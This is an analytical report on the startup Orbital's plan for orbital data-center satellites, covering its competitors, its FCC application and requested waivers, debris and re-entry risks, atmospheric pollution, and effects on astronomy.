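SpaceX plans a constellation of one million data-center satellites called Starmind. Its first design, AI1, spans 230 feet (70 meters) and should offer about as much computing as Starcloud's planned 200-kilowatt satellite, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit*. The first AI1 should launch in late 2027 with a full rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* (2026). SpaceX wants to start mass production as soon as the end of 2027. It often misses its target dates, but even with a two-year delay, it would be mass-producing satellites only about a year after Orbital hopes to launch its first.

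SpaceX has a large cost advantage because it does not have to buy launches. If a Starship flight costs SpaceX $93 a kilogram and it charges customers $500, a two-ton satellite would cost SpaceX about $190,000 to launch and Orbital $1 million. The difference is roughly a quarter of Orbital's other costs for a mass-produced satellite. Starcloud concedes that its costs will stay above SpaceX's. Forethought also sees a reason for SpaceX to sell orbital computing at a loss at first, to secure the market before anyone else has a comparable rocket.

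Access to the rocket may matter more than its price. Dominik suggests that SpaceX may have little use for Starship as a commercial launcher, because Starlink and Starmind will need so many flights. But SpaceX has launched satellites for OneWeb and Amazon, which both compete with Starlink, as well as Google's Suncatcher prototype. It will probably sell Orbital a few launches, but it seems less likely to sell a direct competitor 286 a year while its own satellites are waiting to launch.

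Poon told TechRadar that the two companies are "in different lanes", because Musk would focus on his own chips and AI models. The point about chips has weakened since the spring, because SpaceX has chosen Nvidia's hardware for its first data-center satellites. The point about AI models is stronger, since a lab that competes with SpaceX's models may prefer not to depend on SpaceX for computing and could turn to an independent operator. The lab would still depend on SpaceX indirectly if that operator needs Starship to launch its satellites and Starlink to reach its customers.

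### The other competitors

Starcloud has the most similar plan to Orbital's and is well ahead. It raised money in August at a $2.3 billion valuation, bringing its total funding to $450 million, 90 times what Orbital has announced. Nvidia and the network-equipment maker Cisco invested. Starcloud has booked shared flights in 2027 for two 8-kilowatt satellites, with US government agencies among the customers, and is building production lines for the 200-kilowatt model that follows. But Dina points out that the company has set aside part of the new money for launches it has not secured. Orbital is in a weaker position to secure launches than Starcloud, which has more money and a working satellite.

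Cowboy Space, which was called Aetherflux until this spring, decided to build its own rocket because it couldn't find one, according to SatNews (2026). It raised $275 million in May at a valuation of $2 billion, bringing its total to about $325 million (Warfield, 2026). The rocket's upper stage would stay in orbit as a data center of about a megawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies. The design is clever because an ordinary upper stage is expensive hardware that does nothing after it releases its cargo. It is also very risky. Large new rockets usually take longer and cost more than their builders expect, and Cowboy Space has to develop one alongside a data center ten times as powerful as Orbital's satellite.

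Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket can carry 45 tons to low orbit, and its booster first landed successfully in November 2025. The company has announced a larger version that would carry more than 70 tons and may be ready in 2027. But it shelved its reusable upper stage after working on it from 2021 to 2025, and Forethought sees no way for New Glenn to approach Starship's costs without one.

Google can fund Suncatcher from its other businesses, and because it makes its own AI chips, it does not have to pay Nvidia's profit margin. But it has no rocket, and its satellites would fly in close formation, which is harder than flying independently, as Orbital's would.

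| Company | Money | Satellite design | Rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Orbital** | $5 million | Independent satellites of 100 kW; up to 250 kW for Orbital-1 | Has to buy launches |
| **SpaceX** | Public company with income from launches and Starlink | Independent satellites with one rack each, 70 meters across | Owns Falcon 9 and Starship |
| **Starcloud** | $450 million | 8 kW in 2027, then 200 kW | Shared flights booked for 2027; later launches not secured |
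| **Cowboy Space** | About $325 million | Upper stage that becomes a data center of about 1 MW | Building its own |
| **Blue Origin** | Backed by Jeff Bezos | Constellation of separate satellites | Owns New Glenn, now out of service |
| **Google** | Income from its other businesses | Satellites in close formation | Has to buy launches |

### Room for a small company

Poon told Payload that the main challenge is cost rather than competition, and that companies that manage their costs will succeed. But Orbital controls few of its costs. It buys chips from Nvidia, launches from SpaceX, its satellite platform from Reflex and its connection to customers from a relay network. It can save money on cooling, shielding, assembly and software, but those are a small part of the total, and a larger company can spend more to improve each of them.

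The industry is also moving toward companies that do everything themselves. Analysys Mason's *Orbital data centres are the new space cloud layer* (2026) concludes that operators will need to combine launch access, satellite deployment and computing in one system. SpaceX already does this, and Cowboy Space is trying to. Orbital relies on partners, which keeps its early costs down but leaves it dependent on their decisions.

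Poon compares the market to cloud computing, where several very large companies all make money. But those companies can buy land, power and chips from many suppliers, while companies in orbit would all need the same rocket, at least until another company builds a fully reusable one. The smaller firms that rent out GPUs today might be a closer comparison. They did well when the big cloud companies could not meet demand, and a long power shortage on the ground could give Orbital a similar opportunity.

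A few thousand satellites, or even a few dozen, would be a more realistic business than 100,000. At the mass-production cost, twenty satellites would come to about $70–80 million, which a startup with a successful test flight could plausibly raise. At today's shared launch price, the total would be closer to $350 million, still less than Starcloud has raised. Orbital could sell that capacity to governments or to AI companies that want a supplier other than SpaceX.

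If Orbital's cooling system works, the company could also sell it to other satellite builders, who will need one, instead of launching satellites and selling computing. Or a larger company could buy Orbital outright. S&P Global describes a wave of such deals in the space industry this year, including Amazon's purchase of the satellite operator Globalstar for more than $11 billion and Rocket Lab's agreement to buy Iridium for $8 billion. Orbital would fetch far less, because Globalstar and Iridium already had working satellites and customers. But its investors have put in only $5 million, so they could do well from a sale even if the constellation never flies.

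## The FCC application, space debris and the night sky

Orbital needs an FCC license before it can fly its own satellites. In June, it applied to fly up to 100,000 of them (SAT-LOA-20260624-00251), and by early December the agency had not announced a decision. The decision should not affect Pathfinder, because the host satellite's owner normally obtains the license for its radio.

### What Orbital asked for

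The FCC does not license the lasers that would carry customers' data, but the backup radio on each satellite brings the constellation under the agency's rules, including those on debris. According to the FCC notice, the radio would transmit to Earth at 18.8 to 19.3 gigahertz and receive at 28.6 to 29.1 gigahertz. SpaceX and Starcloud want to use the same frequencies for the same purpose. In its application, Starcloud (2026) promises not to cause interference at those frequencies and asks for no protection from other users.

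The FCC accepted Orbital's application for filing on July 31, but this was not an approval. The agency can still return the application if further review finds a problem, and it may have to decide on earlier applications first. Opponents normally have 30 days to object. The Center for Space Environmentalism, an advocacy group, lists a comment on Orbital's application on the page for its *Response to the SpaceX Ex Parte communication re* (2026). No objection from a large company or scientific society has turned up, perhaps because they were focused on SpaceX's much larger plan.

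### Five rules Orbital wants waived

The notice lists the five rules only by number. SpaceX asked for waivers of the same rules, and the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes what each waiver would do.

| Rule | What it normally requires | Effect of a waiver |
|---|---|---|
| **25.156 and 25.157** | The FCC considers companies that want the same frequencies together, in a "processing round" | Orbital gets its own decision without waiting for a round |
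| **25.164** | The company launches half its satellites within six years and the rest within nine | No deadlines |
| **25.165** | The company posts a bond of $1 million, rising to $5 million over six years, and can lose it by missing a deadline | No money at risk |
| **25.114(a)(1)** | The company fills in a standard form with details of its orbits, beams and radio channels | Less detail on the form |

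The deadlines and the bond matter most. Without waivers, a license granted in 2027 would require 50,000 satellites by 2033, and the bond would eventually equal all the money Orbital has announced. (An insurer would issue the bond for a fee, but it might demand collateral from such a young company.)

The FCC created both rules to prevent warehousing, in which a company holds frequencies or orbits that it is not committed to using. SpaceX argues that the rules make little sense for a satellite that uses radio only as a backup, because the satellite does not keep anyone else off the frequencies. This argument is good for radio but weaker for orbits, since a reserved altitude can affect other companies' plans even if the satellites there never transmit. The FCC has proposed dropping the bond and the deadlines for systems outside a processing round.

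With the waivers, Orbital would face almost no penalty for asking for too many satellites. With a license for 100,000, it would not have to apply again each time it expanded, and it would be ahead of later applicants in the queue. The license would also help Orbital raise money, because investors could see that regulation would not limit its growth.

But applying for 100,000 satellites means Orbital has to defend the environmental effects of all of them when it has firm plans for only one. An application for 100 would have covered several years of realistic growth and given opponents much less to object to.

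### One approval and four applications waiting

On November 25, the FCC approved SpaceX's constellation of up to one million data-center satellites. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that five American companies plan such constellations and that only SpaceX had approval by then.

| Company | Satellites | Accepted for filing | Status in late November 2026 |
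|---|---|---|---|
| **SpaceX** | Up to 1,000,000 | February 4 | Approved November 25 |
| **Starcloud** | Up to 88,000 | March 13 | Pending |
| **Blue Origin** | 51,600 | Filed March 19; acceptance date not found | Pending |
| **Cowboy Space** | 20,000 | Filed May 11; acceptance date not found | Pending |
| **Orbital** | Up to 100,000 | July 31 | Pending |

Advanced Television's *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites* (2026) gives the date for Starcloud, and SoftwareSeni's *SpaceX and the Million-Satellite FCC Filing* gives the figures for Blue Origin. The FCC notice on Cowboy Space gives the number of satellites. In September, the agency asked the company for the satellites' size, according to SatNews' *The FCC Asked Cowboy Space How Big Its Satellites Are* (2026). Orbital may avoid that question because its application reportedly gives a span and a mass.

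SpaceX had asked for no deployment deadlines, but the FCC requires it to have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, 10 percent of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. These intervals match those the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, sets for large constellations. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) adds that SpaceX must report twice a year on how many satellites it has launched and removed from service.

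The FCC took almost ten months to decide on SpaceX's application. At the same pace, Orbital would have an answer around April 2027. If the FCC set the same terms as it did for SpaceX, Orbital would need one satellite in orbit by 2034, 10,000 by 2036 and all 100,000 by 2041. Orbital-1 could meet the first deadline even if it launched more than five years late. The second would be much harder to meet, because 10,000 satellites would cost at least $33 billion even with cheap launches.

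Approval seems likely if Orbital's debris plan withstands review. When FCC Chairman Brendan Carr announced the SpaceX decision, he said that "competitor constellations" would also help extend America's lead in AI. It would also be awkward for the agency to approve a million satellites for the largest company and refuse a startup a tenth as many.

### A plan or a placeholder

Amazon Leo (2026) petitioned the FCC in March to reject SpaceX's application for a million satellites as incomplete. SpaceX had supplied partial technical data for three satellites, or 0.0003 percent of the total, and had not settled on a design. It asked for altitudes anywhere from 500 to 2,000 kilometers. Amazon called the application "a speculative placeholder" and estimated that launching all the satellites would take centuries, even with all the world's launch capacity. Other companies would have to plan around a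 constellation that might never exist.

SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) replies that Amazon contradicts itself by calling the plan both unrealistic and a threat to competition. But the two complaints are compatible, since a company can hinder its rivals by reserving something it never uses. SpaceX's better reply is that it wants no exclusive right to any orbit. It has also launched more than 10,000 satellites, while Carr has said that Amazon will be about 1,000 satellites short at its next deadline.

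Both companies have an interest in the outcome. Amazon rents out computing on the ground, and Blue Origin, which Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos owns, applied for its own orbital data centers 13 days after Amazon's petition. In January, SpaceX told the FCC that bonds should be high enough to deter speculative applications, and ten days later it asked for an exemption from the bond.

Amazon's argument applies more strongly to Orbital, which has never launched a satellite. In comments on one of the data-center applications, the Secure World Foundation, a research group that works on keeping space usable, urged the FCC to deny or postpone every waiver until the applicant provides enough technical detail to assess the risks at full scale. That would be a sensible condition for Orbital too. The company could fly Orbital-1, measure how well it steers and how often it fails, and then ask the FCC to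 approve more satellites.

### Room in the dawn-dusk orbit

Starcloud wants dawn-dusk orbits at 600 to 850 kilometers, and Orbital wants sun-synchronous ones at 500 to 850. In March, SpaceX submitted an example layout with about 245,000 sun-synchronous satellites between 707 and 744 kilometers, within both companies' ranges. According to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026), the license SpaceX eventually received covers altitudes from 500 to 1,002 kilometers.

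SpaceX says its whole constellation would occupy only 0.005 percent of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometers. The arithmetic is right. Its example layout has 1,544 rings of satellites, and SpaceX treats each ring as a tube one kilometer wide:

1,544 × 0.785 km² × 45,000 km ≈ 55 million cubic kilometers

The region has a volume of 1.1 trillion cubic kilometers, but the percentage of it that satellites occupy is a poor measure of collision risk. Cars cover a tiny part of a country's land and still collide because their paths cross. The Center for Space Environmentalism calls SpaceX's argument the "volume" fallacy.

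In a dawn-dusk orbit, though, the paths don't have to cross. Each of SpaceX's sun-synchronous rings would hold about 11,000 satellites, spaced around 4 kilometers apart and all moving in the same direction at the same speed. At that spacing, Orbital's 100,000 satellites would fill nine rings. If those rings were as close together as SpaceX's, nearly 2 kilometers apart in altitude, they would occupy about 15 of the 350 kilometers that Orbital has requested. There is enough room for every applicant as long as the satellites work and all the operators cooperate.

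Operators would also have to agree on a direction of travel. A dawn-dusk satellite can cross the equator northward at either dawn or dusk, and the two groups travel around nearly the same circle in opposite directions. At equal altitudes, their satellites could meet over the equator at a relative speed of almost 15 kilometers a second. Starcloud's application specifies a 6:00 crossing, while the notice on Orbital gives no crossing time. Orbital would have a reason to use both groups, since each could cover for the other during eclipses. It would then have to keep the two groups at different altitudes, and every other operator nearby would have to do the same.

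No authority assigns these altitudes worldwide. Blue Origin asked the FCC to state in SpaceX's license that the license gives no right to particular orbits, and SpaceX dismissed this as a truism. Companies from other countries also plan orbital data centers, and the FCC cannot tell a Chinese operator which direction to fly its satellites.

Satellites also have to pass through other companies' rings on their way up and down. Operators usually move a satellite when the estimated chance of a collision reaches 1 in 10,000. SpaceX promises in its *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S* to act at 1 in 100,000. Large satellites trigger more collision warnings. If each satellite is treated as a ball, two that span 100 meters present 100 times the target area of two that span 10 meters. The satellites are actually thin strips, so the true risk is smaller, but an operator has to know exactly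 how both are oriented before it can ignore a warning.

### Limits written for one satellite at a time

The FCC limits the risk from each satellite. These limits are reasonable for a single spacecraft but allow a lot of damage when a company flies 100,000.

| Limit for each satellite | Result if 100,000 satellites only just met it |
|---|---|
| **Less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a large object** | 100 collisions |
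| **At most a 1 in 100 chance that small debris prevents disposal** | 1,000 stranded satellites |
| **At least a 99 percent chance of successful disposal** | 1,000 failed disposals |
| **Less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that falling parts hurt someone** | 10 people hurt or killed |

These totals cover one generation of satellites, and some stranded satellites would be counted in both the second and third rows. Amazon used the same reasoning against SpaceX, whose million satellites could leave 10,000 failures at a 99 percent success rate.

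A good operator can do far better than the limits require. SpaceX told the FCC in March that it had only one inactive satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation. But most Starlink satellites fly low enough that dead ones fall out of orbit within a few years, so this count misses earlier failures. Amazon points out that the data-center satellites will also have a very different design. Orbital does not yet have a track record.

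The FCC lets an operator assume zero collision risk while a satellite can still steer effectively. Whether Orbital meets the first limit will therefore depend mostly on satellites that fail in orbit.

### How long a dead satellite stays up

The FCC wants satellites in low orbit to re-enter the atmosphere within five years of the end of their mission. A working satellite can lower its own orbit, but a dead one comes down only as the thin air slows it. The air at 850 kilometers is roughly 90 times thinner than at 500.

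Large, light satellites lose altitude faster than compact ones because they catch more air for their weight. The table compares an ordinary satellite with a dead, randomly tumbling two-ton satellite that has 400 square meters of panels and catches ten times as much air per kilogram. The estimates are only a guide because they use a standard model of average air density, and the real density at these heights varies several-fold with the Sun's 11-year cycle.

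| Starting altitude | Satellite like Orbital's | Ordinary satellite |
|---|---|---|
| **500 km** | About 3 months | About 2.5 years |
| **600 km** | About 1 year | About 12 years |
| **700 km** | About 5 years | About 50 years |
| **850 km** | About 30 years | About 300 years |

Below about 700 kilometers, a failed satellite would probably meet the five-year limit without any help. At 850 kilometers, it would be a large, uncontrolled target for decades. Suppose that about 2,500 tracked objects, mostly debris, are between 800 and 900 kilometers at any moment, which is roughly right today. That region has a volume of about 65 billion cubic kilometers, and objects there typically meet at about 10 kilometers a second. A tumbling satellite with 400 square meters of panels presents an average target of 200 square meters, or 0.0002 square kilometers. The chance of a hit in one year is then:

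(2,500 ÷ 65 billion) × 10 × 0.0002 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 0.0024

That is about 1 in 400 a year, so the satellite would reach the FCC's lifetime limit of 1 in 1,000 in about five months. Most hits would go through a thin panel and knock off some fragments. A direct hit on the body would be much worse. NASA usually assumes that an impact of 40 joules per gram of target breaks a satellite up completely, and at 10 kilometers a second, an object of less than 2 kilograms has enough energy to break up a two-ton satellite.

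If Orbital retired 14,300 satellites a year and 1 percent of them failed at 850 kilometers, 143 dead satellites would be added each year, and eventually more than 4,000 would be drifting down at once. Tracked debris would hit several of them each year. At 600 kilometers, the same failure rate would leave fewer than 200 dead satellites in orbit at any time, in a region with much less old debris.

A dead satellite also stops following the dawn-dusk line, because the plane of its orbit turns faster as it sinks. One that starts at 850 kilometers would be more than 30 kilometers lower after ten years, and its orbit would be 25 to 30 degrees out of line with the rings it is falling through. It would cross them at more than 3 kilometers a second. The working satellites could dodge it, but they would have to keep doing so for years.

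Starcloud's application includes some good precautions that Orbital could copy. Starcloud promises to fit each satellite with three independent propulsion systems and to test it at a lower altitude first, so that it falls out of orbit quickly if it fails early. The low-altitude test does not help with satellites that fail later, for example in their sixth year.

The simplest solution would be to keep the satellites in lower orbits. Radiation is weaker there too, although the satellites would spend more time in the Earth's shadow and need more propellant to stay up. The FCC could limit Orbital to the part of its range below 700 kilometers, at least until it shows that its satellites can dispose of themselves reliably.

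### Metal in the upper atmosphere

A satellite mostly burns up on re-entry, leaving its metal in the atmosphere as fine particles. Replacing 14,300 two-ton satellites a year would send 28,600 tons of hardware into the atmosphere.

Murphy and colleagues sampled the stratosphere from a research aircraft and reported in 2023 that about a tenth of the larger sulfuric-acid particles there already contained metals from spacecraft. Aluminum worries researchers most, because aluminum oxide can speed up the reactions in which chlorine destroys ozone.

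Ferreira and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a typical 250-kilogram satellite produces about 30 kilograms of aluminum oxide as it burns. If Orbital's satellites produced the same amount for their weight, the total would be:

14,300 × 2,000 kg × 30 ÷ 250 ≈ 3,400 tons a year

The same study estimated that all re-entries in 2022 produced about 17 tons, and that the large constellations companies were planning when it came out would produce 360 tons a year. Orbital's full constellation alone would therefore produce about 200 times the 2022 amount. The comparison is rough because a satellite with carbon-fiber radiators and racks of computers has a different mix of materials. The effect on ozone is even less certain, partly because the particles may take decades to drift down to the ozone layer, so many more would already be drifting down before anyone could measure the damage.

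Starcloud promises that its satellites will burn up completely so that nothing hits anyone on the ground, but this also leaves as much metal as possible in the air. SpaceX is considering sending some of its satellites to higher orbits or into orbit around the Sun instead of letting them burn up. That would avoid the pollution, but it takes a lot of propellant, and Amazon warns that dead satellites in higher Earth orbits could collide there for generations. SpaceX has also offered to study the atmospheric effects with federal agencies and to expand in phases. The study would be useful, but SpaceX would decide for itself whether the results justified slowing down.

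### Brightness and heat

*1.7 Million Satellites* (Canales, 2026) reports that companies have applied to launch about 1.7 million satellites, compared with about 14,500 in orbit in July. It also covers a European Southern Observatory study that recommends a worldwide limit of 100,000 satellites, which Orbital's application would use up by itself.

That limit also assumes that every satellite is fainter than magnitude 7. Fainter objects have higher magnitudes, and the faintest stars visible to the naked eye under a dark sky are around magnitude 6. People therefore can't see a magnitude-7 satellite unaided, but it still leaves a streak in telescope images. SpaceX is aiming for magnitude 7, while Starcloud promises "established brightness mitigation measures" without giving a number.

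Reaching magnitude 7 would take careful design. A 400-square-meter panel that reflected a tenth of the sunlight straight at an observer 700 kilometers away would have a magnitude of about −0.3, as bright as some of the brightest stars. A magnitude 7 satellite would send the observer about 1/800 as much light. The dawn-dusk orbit helps, because the arrays face the Sun and people on the night side mostly see their unlit backs. But the satellite's radiators and body can also reflect light, and a satellite that loses control may flash as it tumbles.

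The satellites would be most noticeable around sunrise and sunset. If all 100,000 flew in dawn-dusk orbits at 700 kilometers, someone directly below their orbits would have about 14,000 above the horizon at once, nearly 5,000 of them more than 30 degrees up. Near the equator in March and September, by the time the sky was fully dark, the band of satellites would sink to within about 10 degrees of the horizon, where telescopes rarely point. At higher latitudes and in other seasons, it would stay up longer. Astronomers who search for asteroids close to the Sun would be affected most, because they have to work in twilight.

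Dark coatings cannot hide the satellites from infrared telescopes, because the radiators unavoidably glow in the infrared. A radiator at 20 to 40°C glows most strongly at wavelengths of 9 to 10 micrometers, which ground-based telescopes observe. By a rough calculation, a radiator giving off 100 kilowatts would look about a thousand times as bright at those wavelengths from 700 kilometers away as Vega, one of the brightest stars. Each satellite would cross a telescope's view quickly.

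In its comments on Starcloud, the American Astronomical Society (2026) wrote that a full assessment would need far more detail than the application gives, and that the effects could be much worse than it described. Orbital's constellation would have slightly more satellites than Starcloud's and presumably similar arrays and radiators, so the same concerns apply.

### Whose job it is to object

The FCC ruled in the SpaceX case that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed". It wants the FCC to consider effects on telescopes because no other licensing agency can.

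Earthjustice, an environmental law group, had already sought a broader review in July, when it filed a *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) on behalf of environmental and scientific organizations. It asked for one study of all the orbital data centers. It also wanted the FCC to stop granting licenses until the study was finished, according to its *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals*. The FCC approved SpaceX's constellation four and a half months later without waiting for a study. A joint study makes sense because the effect on the atmosphere depends on the total amount of metal rather than each company's share.

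The legal dispute is about the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. SpaceX argues that the law does not cover activities in space whose effects are outside the United States, that other agencies already review launches, and that a federal appeals court has upheld the FCC's earlier refusals to do such studies. This is convincing for a satellite in orbit but less so for re-entry, because the particles spread through the atmosphere, including over the United States.

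The FCC's treatment of Reflect Orbital, an unrelated company, suggests that even strong objections from astronomers will not block a license. Reflect Orbital wants to use orbiting mirrors to shine sunlight on the ground at night. The FCC approved its first satellite in July on the condition that the company keep the commitments in its application (FCC, 2026). If the agency set the same condition for Orbital, any promises in the company's application about brightness or disposal would become binding, so astronomers have good reason to press it for specific numbers now.

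DarkSky International, which campaigns against light pollution, asked the full commission to overturn the Reflect Orbital decision (SatNews, *DarkSky International Petitions Full FCC to Overturn Approval*, 2026). FCC staff also issued the SpaceX order, so its opponents can ask for the same review and then go to court. Pultarova's *Pollution and collision risks* (2026) reports that groups in the United States and abroad are looking for ways to overturn that order. If a court required an environmental study, Orbital's application would probably have to wait for the study too. Orbital could still apply separately for a license for Orbital-1, as Reflect Orbital did for its first mirror.
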